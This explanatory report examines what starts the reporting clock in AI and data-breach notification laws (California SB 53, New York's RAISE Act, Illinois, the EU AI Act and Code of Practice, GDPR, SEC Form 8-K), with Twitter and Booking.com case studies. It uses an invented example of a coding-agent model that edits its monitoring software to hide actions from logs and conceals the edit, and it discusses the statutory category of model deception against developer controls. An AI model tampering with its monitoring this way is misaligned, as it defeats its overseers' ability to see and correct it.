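# When the reporting deadline begins in AI notification laws: occurrence, awareness, reasonable belief or determination

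## How a reporting deadline works and which AI laws have one

Incident notification laws require an organisation to tell a public authority, within a fixed time, that something has gone seriously wrong. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required this for personal data breaches since 2018. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), added a similar duty for cybersecurity incidents at public companies. Companies that build the most capable AI models now have such duties too. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect a year later. In the EU, a Code of Practice under the AI Act sets reporting times for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

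Governments want these reports largely because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Its list of remaining tasks includes making sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. How soon that information must arrive depends on the length of the deadline and the event that starts it, which people tend to confuse.

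### Trigger and reporting period

A deadline consists of a trigger, which is the event or state of mind from which the law counts, and a reporting period, which is the time allowed after the trigger. Most commentary compares only the periods. The July 2026 guide to frontier AI laws from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes New York's incident reporting as more rapid than California's, at 72 hours versus 15 days. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, draws the same contrast. New York's reporting probably is faster, but the periods alone can't establish this because they have different triggers.

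Suppose a model causes an injury on March 1 and its developer finds out on March 3. If the law allows 15 days from discovery, the report is due by March 18. If the law instead allows 72 hours from the company's formal conclusion that the event qualifies, there is no deadline until the company reaches that conclusion. If a review committee reaches it on March 20, the report is due on March 23, five days later than under the 15-day law. A review that lasts until May would delay the deadline further.

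The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law, would extend the GDPR's breach-reporting period from 72 to 96 hours, as Faegre Drinker's *European Union's Digital Omnibus Package, Part II* (2025) explains. It had not become law by late August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The period would still start when a company becomes aware of a breach, so the extra day would make little difference to a company that takes three weeks to become aware of one.

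The proposal would also raise the threshold, meaning how serious an event has to be before anyone must report it. Orbiq's *GDPR Article 33* distinguishes the threshold from the trigger. Becoming aware of a breach starts the 72 hours, but a breach unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk needs no report. The threshold still affects timing, because a company that hasn't decided whether an event is serious enough can argue that its reporting period hasn't begun. The strength of that argument depends on how the trigger is worded.

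### From the event to the report

In an invented example, a developer uses its own model as a coding agent inside the company. The event occurs one night, when the model edits the software that monitors it so that some of its actions no longer appear in the logs, and hides the edit.

Some days later, an automated check detects that the logs have become shorter than usual. The alert sits in a queue with several hundred others until an engineer opens it, finds the altered file and traces the change to the model's session. The company now has enough facts for a reasonable belief that something reportable has happened. Colleagues confirm it by ruling out other explanations, such as a bug or a forgotten test. Lawyers and safety staff then meet and formally conclude that the statute covers the event, and the company files its report.

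Incidents won't always follow this order or pace. After a public disaster, the signal, the facts and the confirmation may all arrive within an hour. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may give no signal for months, or the signal may come from outside the developer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, has signatories look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

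A developer can gain time at three places along this path, on purpose or not.

The first is detection. The developer decides how much to log, how sensitive to make its alerts and how many people review them. A company that monitors less finds out about incidents later. It may also learn less about them, because the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of a serious incident, as the Code's recitals warn.

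Escalating an incident inside the company can also cause delay. Even when everyone acts in good faith, an engineer may know everything that matters while the people responsible for reporting know nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to make sure their internal workflows let them distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. This sorting is sensible, but it takes time.

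Next, the company concludes that the event qualifies. It can delay this step by asking for more evidence, commissioning an outside opinion or waiting for the next committee meeting. The SEC's rule makes the step visible by giving the formal conclusion its own date. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to the rule, notes that discovery, conclusion and filing can be days or weeks apart.

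### Five triggers

Legislators have attached the trigger to different points on this path:

- An occurrence trigger starts the period at the event itself, whether or not anyone has noticed it.
- An awareness trigger starts it when the organisation knows of the event.
- A discovery trigger starts it when the organisation finds the incident.
- A reasonable-belief trigger starts it when the organisation has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the incident happened.
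- A determination trigger starts it when the organisation formally concludes that the event qualifies for reporting.

A developer gains no time by being slow at any of the three points under an occurrence trigger, but delay at any of them postpones the deadline under a determination trigger with no further rule. A reasonable-belief trigger doesn't wait for the company to reach a conclusion, but it may not start the deadline for a company that never opens its alerts, because that company may not have learned any facts. Awareness and discovery triggers are harder to classify because either word could mean the moment an engineer sees the altered file or the moment the company is sure what it is looking at. The choice between those readings can move the deadline by weeks.

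### The laws and their wording

Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section of California's law. New York's text is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed its amendments on March 27, 2026. This report also includes the GDPR and the SEC's Form 8-K, which US public companies use to announce important events to investors, for comparison with the AI laws.

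| Law | Words that start the period | Reporting period | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
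| Illinois SB 315 | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
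| GDPR Article 33 | "having become aware of it" | 72 hours where feasible, and without undue delay | National data protection authority | May 25, 2018 |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | "determined by the registrant to be material" | Four business days | SEC, as a public filing | December 18, 2023; smaller companies June 15, 2024 |

In early December 2026, only the Californian and European deadlines for reporting AI incidents are in effect. Illinois has put off its rules on safety frameworks and outside audits until 2028, as Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) explains, but it has not put off its incident reporting rules.

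The EU periods depend on the type of incident. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and METR notes that companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the AI Act.

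All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the risk. In New York and Illinois, the ordinary 72-hour deadline runs from a reasonable belief, so the most urgent reports there depend on a different and arguably looser term.

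None of the state statutes requires the developer to state when its reporting period began. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short plain description. An agency can use the date to work out how long after the incident the report was made. It can't tell when the developer received the first sign of the incident, or when someone there knew enough for the period to begin, unless the developer volunteers this or the agency investigates.

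### Who must report

In the state laws, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The reporting duty covers frontier developers of every size, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face civil penalties for failing to report. The EU starts from a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and the AI Office can exempt models above it or include models below it.

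Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. A hospital or software firm may therefore be the first to see the harm but have no duty under these statutes to tell anybody, and a deadline based on the developer's knowledge cannot begin until the developer learns of the incident. California partly works around this by taking reports from the public as well as from developers, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so the state may hear of an incident before the developer does.

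### What counts as a critical safety incident

The event that developers must report in all three states is a critical safety incident, and the definitions match almost word for word. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
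3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime, such as murder or theft, committed without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Clark Hill's summary of the Illinois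 act mistakenly lists the harm threshold and the conduct as alternatives, which would cover far more events than the statute does.

The incidents involving weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control all require actual harm. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody is not a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois, but under the EU Code it can be a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting period. When harm has occurred, the event is often obvious, but it is unclear whether the model contributed to it. A death may be public knowledge the same day, but the developer may need weeks to analyze its logs and connect the death to a conversation with its model.

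Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that can arise before any harm has been done. It leaves no injured person or police report, and often nobody outside the company can notice it. Whether it qualifies depends on a judgement about risk. In the invented case above, the engineer can establish that the model hid its edit to the monitoring software, but the statute also requires that the manner of the deception demonstrate a materially increased risk of an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It gives no baseline for the increase and no measure of what is material. Two competent safety teams could read the same logs and honestly disagree, and a company that would prefer not to report can easily argue that the increase wasn't material. Even a reasonable-belief trigger doesn't remove the difficulty, because the company must believe that a critical safety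 incident has occurred, and for deception that includes a belief about the risk.

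## Occurrence: deadlines that run from the event itself

Under an occurrence trigger, the deadline runs from the event itself. To check whether a report was on time, a regulator only has to establish when the event happened, regardless of what people inside the company knew or believed. This leaves developers less discretion than any other trigger does.

How well an occurrence deadline works depends on when the organisation learns of the event. A company knows about a large training run months before it starts, and about a contract when it signs. It may learn of a theft long afterwards, or never. None of the state or EU deadlines for AI incidents runs from occurrence, but the EU uses an occurrence trigger for a notice that developers must give about the models themselves.

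### Notice of a model above the compute threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*).

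The two-week deadline can therefore run from the crossing of the threshold or from a forecast that it will be crossed. The crossing is an occurrence in the strict sense, so it starts the deadline even if nobody was keeping a tally. The forecast depends on knowledge, and Article 52 does not specify whose. A provider cannot delay the deadline by not doing the calculation, because it must still notify within two weeks of the crossing. The forecast can only bring the deadline forward.

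The European Commission (2025) reads the forecast wording broadly in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider may have to give notice before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. The reason, set out in recital 112 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that providers can know beforehand because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance.

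The Commission derives a procedure from this. Before the main training run starts, the provider estimates the total compute it will use. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify. If the estimate falls short, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected use during training and for the rest of the model's life, in case the total reaches the threshold later. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it.

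According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The same page shows that disputing the classification doesn't postpone a provider's obligations. The provider may argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when the provider is told of the decision.

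### Why compute suits an occurrence trigger

A provider can count computing operations and predict them. The Commission accepts two methods. One multiplies the number of passes through the training data by the operations in each pass. The other works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reach.

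Suppose a provider plans a 60-day run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The run would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day, and would end at about 2.1 × 10^25. If it starts on March 1, it crosses the threshold on March 29. If the deadline ran from the crossing, the notice would be due on April 12. But if the provider finished its estimate on February 10, the notice is due on February 24, almost seven weeks earlier and before training has begun.

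The Commission allows an error margin of 30% in this calculation, so the crossing in this example could come anywhere from about three to six weeks into the run. Even at the low end of the estimate, the full run would use about 1.45 × 10^25 operations, so the provider still knows in February that it will cross the threshold.

The margin of error matters more for a provider near the threshold. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24, the true total could be slightly above 10^25, but that estimate would only require it to keep monitoring, not to notify. Providers may choose their own method as long as the result is accurate within the margin "in the providers' best judgement". Under the guidelines, the total covers fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute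 for all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score outputs during training. A provider that wanted to keep its estimate under the threshold would look for flexibility in these rules.

A model can also cross the threshold during later work, with no obvious event to mark the date. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as development of the same model. One team might generate synthetic data and another run reinforcement learning, with neither using an unusual amount of compute. The duty to monitor matters because a provider without a running total could cross the threshold and miss its deadline.

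Compute is also only a proxy for capabilities, which are what the legal category concerns. Nobody can tell from a usage chart when a model acquired a capability, particularly one that nobody has tested for. The occurrence trigger works because the EU attached it to compute, which providers already budget for.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends many parts of the AI Act but does not change Articles 51 and 52. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold and the two-week deadline. The omnibus is separate from the pending proposal to lengthen the GDPR's deadline.

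The threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation from Parliament. A higher threshold would reduce the number of providers who must notify but would not change the trigger.

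The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests bear on a weakness of the compute trigger: the crossing may not depend on what the provider knows, but the provider holds most of the evidence for it. In an open letter, civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The complaint is fair, but compute is easier to check than most things a company might know. There are records of chip counts and running times, some of them held by cloud companies and data centre operators, and regulators don't need to establish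 what an executive knew at a particular time.

### Contracts and resignations

US public companies have had deadlines that run from the event itself for much longer. Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* explains that, under the general rule for Form 8-K, a company must file within four business days after the reportable event. The SEC adopted that period in 2004, when many companies were holding such news for their next quarterly or annual report, and allowed no extensions. In an example from FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*, a company that appoints a new chief executive on a Tuesday must file by 5:30 p.m. the following Monday.

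This is reasonable because the company takes part in the event. It can't sign a merger agreement without knowing that it has, and a director resigns by telling the company. The company therefore knows of the event when it happens, and usually has a dated document recording it. It can change when the deadline starts only by moving the event itself, for instance by signing on Monday instead of Friday.

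Companies still have to use some judgement. They have to report a new contract only if it is material and outside the ordinary course of business, and the four days run even while lawyers disagree about whether it is. If a contract was immaterial at signing and becomes material later, the company doesn't have to file a Form 8-K for it unless it amends the contract, so reassessing the contract doesn't start a new deadline. For seven of the eight items it added in 2004, including new contracts, the SEC gives companies that file late temporary protection from some fraud claims, because these items need more analysis.

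The SEC has kept occurrence triggers mainly for events that a company can hardly miss, and the form generally uses a different trigger where a company might not know of an event when it happens. Shareholders can sell control of a company without its involvement, so the reporting period for a change of control starts when the board or authorised officers become aware of it. For a delisting warning, the period starts when the company receives the stock exchange's notice. A large fall in the value of an asset has no natural date, so the company reports when its board or officers conclude that it must take a charge. The period for cybersecurity incidents also runs from a conclusion by the company.

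### A theft that goes unnoticed for eight months

Suppose thieves copy a developer's model weights on January 10 and the developer notices on September 10. If the law requires a report within 72 hours of the theft, the report was due on January 13. Even if the developer files within an hour of finding the theft, the report is 240 days late. A 15-day period would move the due date only to January 25, still more than seven months before the discovery.

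The date of a hidden event is less certain than the date of a contract. The thieves may have broken into the network in December and copied the weights in small pieces over several weeks, so the occurrence could be the break-in, the copying of the first file or the copying of the last. Because the three states require actual harm, the occurrence could also be the day somebody gets hurt.

Deception by a model has the opposite problem. The logs may show to the second when a model hid an edit from its developer, but the risk is hard to judge. An occurrence trigger wouldn't settle that judgement, but the deadline would run while the developer debated it, so a developer that took too long could miss the deadline.

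A summary can easily blur occurrence with discovery. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, opens with a synopsis in which developers must report within 15 days "of the incident". Later, it gives the deadline as 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which is also the wording of the enacted law. The synopsis is probably shorthand. But if a model injured someone on January 10 and its developer first learned of the incident on September 10, the deadline would be January 25 under the synopsis and September 25 under the statute.

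### The impossibility objection and the replies to it

A strict occurrence trigger for hidden events violates the old legal maxim that the law doesn't compel the impossible. It also treats very different developers alike. A developer whose excellent monitoring is defeated by a foreign intelligence service and one that keeps almost no logs may both miss the deadline by the same 240 days.

The practical objection seems more serious than the one about fairness. A developer that reports in September also admits that it missed its deadline, and if it stays quiet, perhaps nobody will find out. A rule meant to get information to the government would then give the developer a reason to withhold it once it has something to report.

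One reply is to keep the occurrence trigger and excuse reasonable ignorance. The report would still be late, but the developer would avoid any penalty if it showed that a competent company would not have found the theft sooner. This answers most of the fairness objection, and it eases the worry about admissions if developers trust regulators to grant the excuse. It also reopens the argument about what the developer should have known, which an occurrence trigger was supposed to avoid. The excuse still has an advantage over an awareness trigger, because the developer has to explain why it took eight months, rather than the agency having to show that somebody knew earlier.

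Another reply is that the harshness is useful, because a developer whose ignorance never delays the deadline has a reason to log more, review its alerts sooner and look for thefts it would otherwise miss. This is partly right, but the incentive depends on the size of the penalty, and California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for companies with revenue above $500 million. The incentive also doesn't help when better monitoring wouldn't have caught the thief. If the law doesn't excuse late discovery, it may even discourage searching, because the developer that searches hardest will find the most old incidents and have the most late reports to file.

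Article 52 mostly avoids these problems because a provider can forecast the event. A developer learns of a theft only afterward, if at all, so legislatures can't directly copy the EU's pairing of a forecast with the crossing. A legislature could still borrow the idea of a backstop by counting the ordinary deadline from awareness and adding an outer limit of, say, six months from the event, after which any report must explain why detection took so long. An honest developer would have to write only a few more paragraphs, and the agency would learn how the developer found the incident, which none of the three state laws now requires developers to report.

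## Awareness: the GDPR's 72 hours and the EU's AI incident rules

When the reporting period starts at awareness, a developer that finds a theft eight months late still gets the full period. This is fairer to the victim of a hidden attack than starting the period at occurrence, but it means regulators have to establish what an organisation knew and when. EU data protection authorities have done this since 2018, and their decisions are probably the best guide to how the EU's AI incident rules, which also use awareness, will work.

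### Article 33 of the GDPR

Article 33(1) of the GDPR applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. A controller must report a personal data breach to its national authority without undue delay. If feasible, it must do so within 72 hours of "having become aware" of the breach. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must give reasons for the delay.

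The 72 hours are an outer limit. The controller must also avoid undue delay, so a company that had everything it needed to notify on the first afternoon could be late if it waited until the third day.

### How certain a controller has to be

Article 33 doesn't define awareness. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, interprets the term in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. This is close to the "reasonable belief" in the New York and Illinois laws, although "certainty" is a stronger word than "belief". The EDPB's predecessor adopted the passage in 2017, and the 2023 edition changed only a paragraph about companies outside the EU, apart from editorial changes.

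Some of the examples in the guidelines are easy. A controller that loses a USB key with unencrypted customer data is aware when it realises the key is missing, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the files. If an outsider reports receiving a customer's data by mistake and provides evidence, the controller is aware at once. If the controller detects a possible intrusion into its network, it becomes aware only after it checks its systems and confirms that the intrusion compromised personal data.

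An alert alone doesn't start the 72 hours. After the first signal, which may come from its own systems, a customer or a journalist, the controller may take "a short period of investigation" to establish whether a breach occurred, and it doesn't count as aware during that time. The EDPB expects this investigation to begin as soon as possible and to take longer only in exceptional cases. The controller only has to establish whether there was a breach at this stage, and can work out the cause and extent afterwards.

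The final guidelines don't set a maximum number of hours or days, although a reply to the EDPB's 2022 consultation had asked whether "short" meant a day, a week or a month (Tavares, *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*).

Suppose a controller's monitoring raises an alert at 9:00 on a Monday, and 30 hours of checking confirm that someone has copied customer records. The controller becomes aware at 15:00 on Tuesday and must report by 15:00 on Friday. If nobody opens the alert for a week, the same calculation gives a deadline a week later.

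The EDPB tries to prevent that result. It says that controllers must act on any initial alert, and that an authority may treat a slow response as a failure to notify if a breach did occur. It also derives a duty to become aware in good time from recital 87 of the GDPR, which refers to measures that let a controller "establish immediately" whether there has been a breach. Examples of such measures are analysing logs and having staff report breaches to the appropriate level of management. The EDPB treats detection as part of the security that Article 32 requires, so a company with poor monitoring may violate Article 32 even if its 72 hours never start.

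Under the guidelines, doubt about whether a breach is serious enough to report doesn't delay the start of the 72 hours. The controller assesses the risk to individuals within that period.

### Breaches at a supplier

Controllers often use a processor, a company that handles personal data on their behalf, such as a cloud provider. Under Article 33(2), a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The processor only has to establish that there was a breach, since the controller judges the risk. The EDPB writes that the controller is "in principle" aware once the processor has informed it. The EDPB recommends that processors give notice promptly and send the details later, but the law sets no deadline in hours for them.

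This leaves a gap, because a processor that waits three weeks may delay the controller's deadline by three weeks. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, also made the opposite complaint, that a controller gets time to investigate a possible breach it finds itself but is apparently aware immediately when its processor reports one, even if the processor has misjudged what happened.

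### Incomplete and late reports

A controller that knows there was a breach but not how many people it affected can still report. Article 33(4) allows it to send information in phases, and the numbers can be approximate. The EDPB recommends that the controller mention in its first report what information is still missing. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. If the lost USB key is found, for example, the controller updates the authority.

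Phased reporting makes an early trigger more workable, because a controller can meet its deadline before finishing its investigation. It also weakens the excuse that the controller knew too little to report.

The EDPB accepts some reasons for late notification. A controller that discovers several similar breaches in quick succession may need time to establish their extent. It can then send one "bundled" notification covering all of them, even if this is more than 72 hours after discovering the first. The breaches must involve the same type of data, compromised in the same way over a relatively short time. The EDPB also says late notification shouldn't become a regular practice.

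### Whose awareness counts

Rasle's main complaint was that the guidelines don't specify whose awareness within a company starts the 72 hours. It could be the head of the organisation or any employee. Rasle wrote that this uncertainty leads employees in some companies to deliberately delay telling senior management, because they mistakenly believe the 72 hours won't begin until management knows.

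He thought one passage suggested that any employee's awareness counts, because it describes staff detecting a breach and then reporting it upwards. That is a sensible reading, but the passage is about good internal procedure and doesn't settle the legal question. The EDPB was unlikely to settle it in that consultation, because it had asked for comments only on the paragraph about companies outside the EU in its draft *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022). It left the passage on awareness unchanged.

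By then, regulators had already decided two cases that bear on the question.

### Twitter: aware through another company

The Irish Data Protection Commission's decision *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020) concerned a bug in Twitter's Android app. When users with protected accounts changed their email address, their private tweets became public. The bug dated from November 2014. Twitter could identify 88,726 affected users in the EU and European Economic Area, but its logs went back only to September 2017.

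The controller was Twitter's Dublin subsidiary, Twitter International Company. Its American parent, Twitter, Inc., was the processor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2018 | A contractor that screens bug reports for Twitter, Inc. receives a report of the bug |
| December 29 | The contractor rates the bug low risk and passes it to Twitter, Inc. |
| January 2, 2019 | Twitter, Inc.'s security team reviews the report after the holidays and sees a possible privacy problem |
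| January 3 | Twitter, Inc.'s lawyers decide that it may be a personal data breach |
| January 4 | Twitter, Inc. starts its incident procedure, but staff fail to add the data protection officer to the ticket |
| January 7, 18:00 GMT | The data protection officer hears of the breach at a weekly meeting |
| January 8, 18:08 GMT | The Dublin company notifies the regulator |

The company argued that it became aware on January 7, when its data protection officer heard about the breach, and that it reported about a day later. It relied on the guidelines' statement that a controller is aware once its processor informs it, and on the ordinary meaning of "after having become aware". It also pointed out that other articles of the GDPR already require controllers to make sure their processors report promptly.

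The Data Protection Commission accepted that Twitter learned of the breach on January 7 but decided that it ought to have been aware by January 3 at the latest. Under Twitter's interpretation, the 72 hours would start only when the processor told the controller about the breach, and if it was never told, the controller would never have to report. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on this point, so the regulator applied the Court's general method, which prefers an interpretation that keeps a provision effective over one that defeats its purpose.

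The regulator called the result "constructive awareness", a form of constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to an organisation because it would have had it with reasonable care. If a controller has no effective process for hearing from its processor, or the process fails even once, the controller counts as aware through the processor. The regulator accepted that Twitter's failure was an isolated mistake. Twitter's written procedure combined notifying the lawyers and notifying the data protection officer in one step, and staff assumed the step was complete because the lawyers were already involved.

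Counting from the end of January 3, the 72 hours ran out at the end of January 6, so the report was at least 42 hours late. The Data Protection Commission also criticised the wait from December 29 to January 2, which Twitter blamed on the holiday schedule. The regulator noted in its summary, *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021), that Twitter's services don't stop on weekends and holidays.

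Twitter's records made it harder to establish the date of awareness. In its notification form, "we" could mean either company, and the form gave January 3 as the day the severity of the problem became clear. The regulator's investigator had concluded that the documents couldn't be used to verify when the Dublin company became aware. The regulator found a separate violation of Article 33(5), which requires controllers to document breaches. It had proposed a fine of between $150,000 and $300,000, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, but the EDPB required an increase. The final fine for both violations was $500,000, or about €450,000.

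It isn't obvious how far the decision extends. The finding concerns a breach that a processor already knew about, not one that nobody had noticed. But the regulator reasoned more broadly that the 72-hour rule assumes a controller has internal systems for becoming aware of breaches promptly, and that staff follow them. A regulator could use the same reasoning against a company whose own staff left an alert unopened.

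### Booking.com: aware before the investigation ended

In December 2018, criminals telephoned hotels in the United Arab Emirates, pretended to be Booking.com staff and obtained login details for its reservation system from 40 of them. They gained access to the data of 4,109 guests, including the credit card details of 283, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. Booking.com then received a series of warnings:

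- On January 9, 2019, a hotel emailed about a guest who had complained of a suspicious approach from someone who knew the details of the guest's reservation. (Mayer Brown's *Booking.com fined by Dutch data protection authority* (2021) dates this email to January 8.)
- On January 13, the same hotel reported a similar complaint from a second guest.
- On January 20, Booking.com received another email about the phishing.
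- On January 31, its security team began to investigate, according to Park, in *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by Booking.com B.V*, a student paper.
- On February 4, the team's preliminary report confirmed the breach, and Booking.com told the affected guests.
- On February 7, it notified the Dutch authority.

Booking.com argued that it had to investigate before it could conclude that there had been a breach. The investigation ended on February 4, and the company reported within 72 hours of that date. According to Mayer Brown, it added that without the investigation it would have had nothing useful to report. According to Park, it also argued that its system stored guests' email addresses only in hashed (scrambled) form, so it had at first concluded that the leak came from somewhere else. This is a plausible reason for an honest mistake. However, the company's own notification form gave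 January 10 as the date it became aware, and IAPP (2021), a privacy professionals' association, reports that this date prompted the authority's investigation.

The Dutch authority decided that Booking.com should have been aware on January 13. WSGR Data Advisor (2021), a law firm's blog, lists the authority's reasons. The criminals had used exact reservation details, the hotel manager had suggested Booking.com's system as the likely source, and the subject line of the second email included "fraud", "leaked guest information" and "urgent". The report was therefore due on January 16 and arrived 22 days late. The authority reduced its standard fine of €525,000 to €475,000 because Booking.com had acted to limit the damage to customers. The company didn't appeal.

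The hotel hadn't used the portal that would have alerted the security team directly, and the employee who received the email didn't pass it on immediately. The authority didn't accept this as an excuse. It held that a controller must look into every potential signal of a breach, whatever reporting channel it has agreed with its partners. It also criticised Booking.com for finishing a thorough investigation before reporting, when it could have reported in phases.

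Booking.com's interpretation would have made awareness work like a determination trigger. The 72 hours would have started on February 4 instead of January 13, and later still if the investigation had been slower.

The case is also a partial answer to Rasle. The authority counted the 72 hours from an email to an employee outside the security team, and the Irish regulator counted them from a decision by lawyers at a different company. Neither regulator waited for the people responsible for reporting to find out.

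Even so, both regulators chose a date later than the first signal. January 3 was eight days after the first report of the Twitter bug, and the second email to Booking.com came four days after the first. IAPP quotes Jeroen Terstegge, its country leader for the Netherlands, as saying that the first email alone didn't necessarily amount to awareness. A controller can therefore still gain some days before the 72 hours begin, particularly if the early signs are weak.

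Both regulators also had written evidence, including tickets, emails and the companies' own forms. It would be harder to tell when a company became aware of an incident if its staff had discussed their suspicions only by phone.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours after awareness and limit reports to breaches that are likely to result in a high risk to people. This is already the test for whether a controller must tell the affected individuals.

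The extra day wouldn't have helped either company. Booking.com's report would have been due on January 17 and arrived 21 days late. Twitter's would have been due by the end of January 7 and arrived at least 18 hours late. The higher threshold might have mattered more. Booking.com's breach would still have met it, because the Dutch authority thought the risk to customers was high. Twitter had described the potential impact of its bug as "significant", so it's arguable whether that breach would have met the threshold.

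A higher threshold could also change when the period starts. Under the current guidelines, a controller assesses the risk after the 72 hours have begun. If the final text includes high risk in its description of the breach, a controller could argue that it isn't aware of a reportable breach until it has assessed the risk. The EDPB could reject this argument, but it would have to do so explicitly in new guidance.

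The proposal is still under negotiation. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the next step is three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Their position includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches controllers must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). No obligation had changed as of November 3, when that article was published.

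### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

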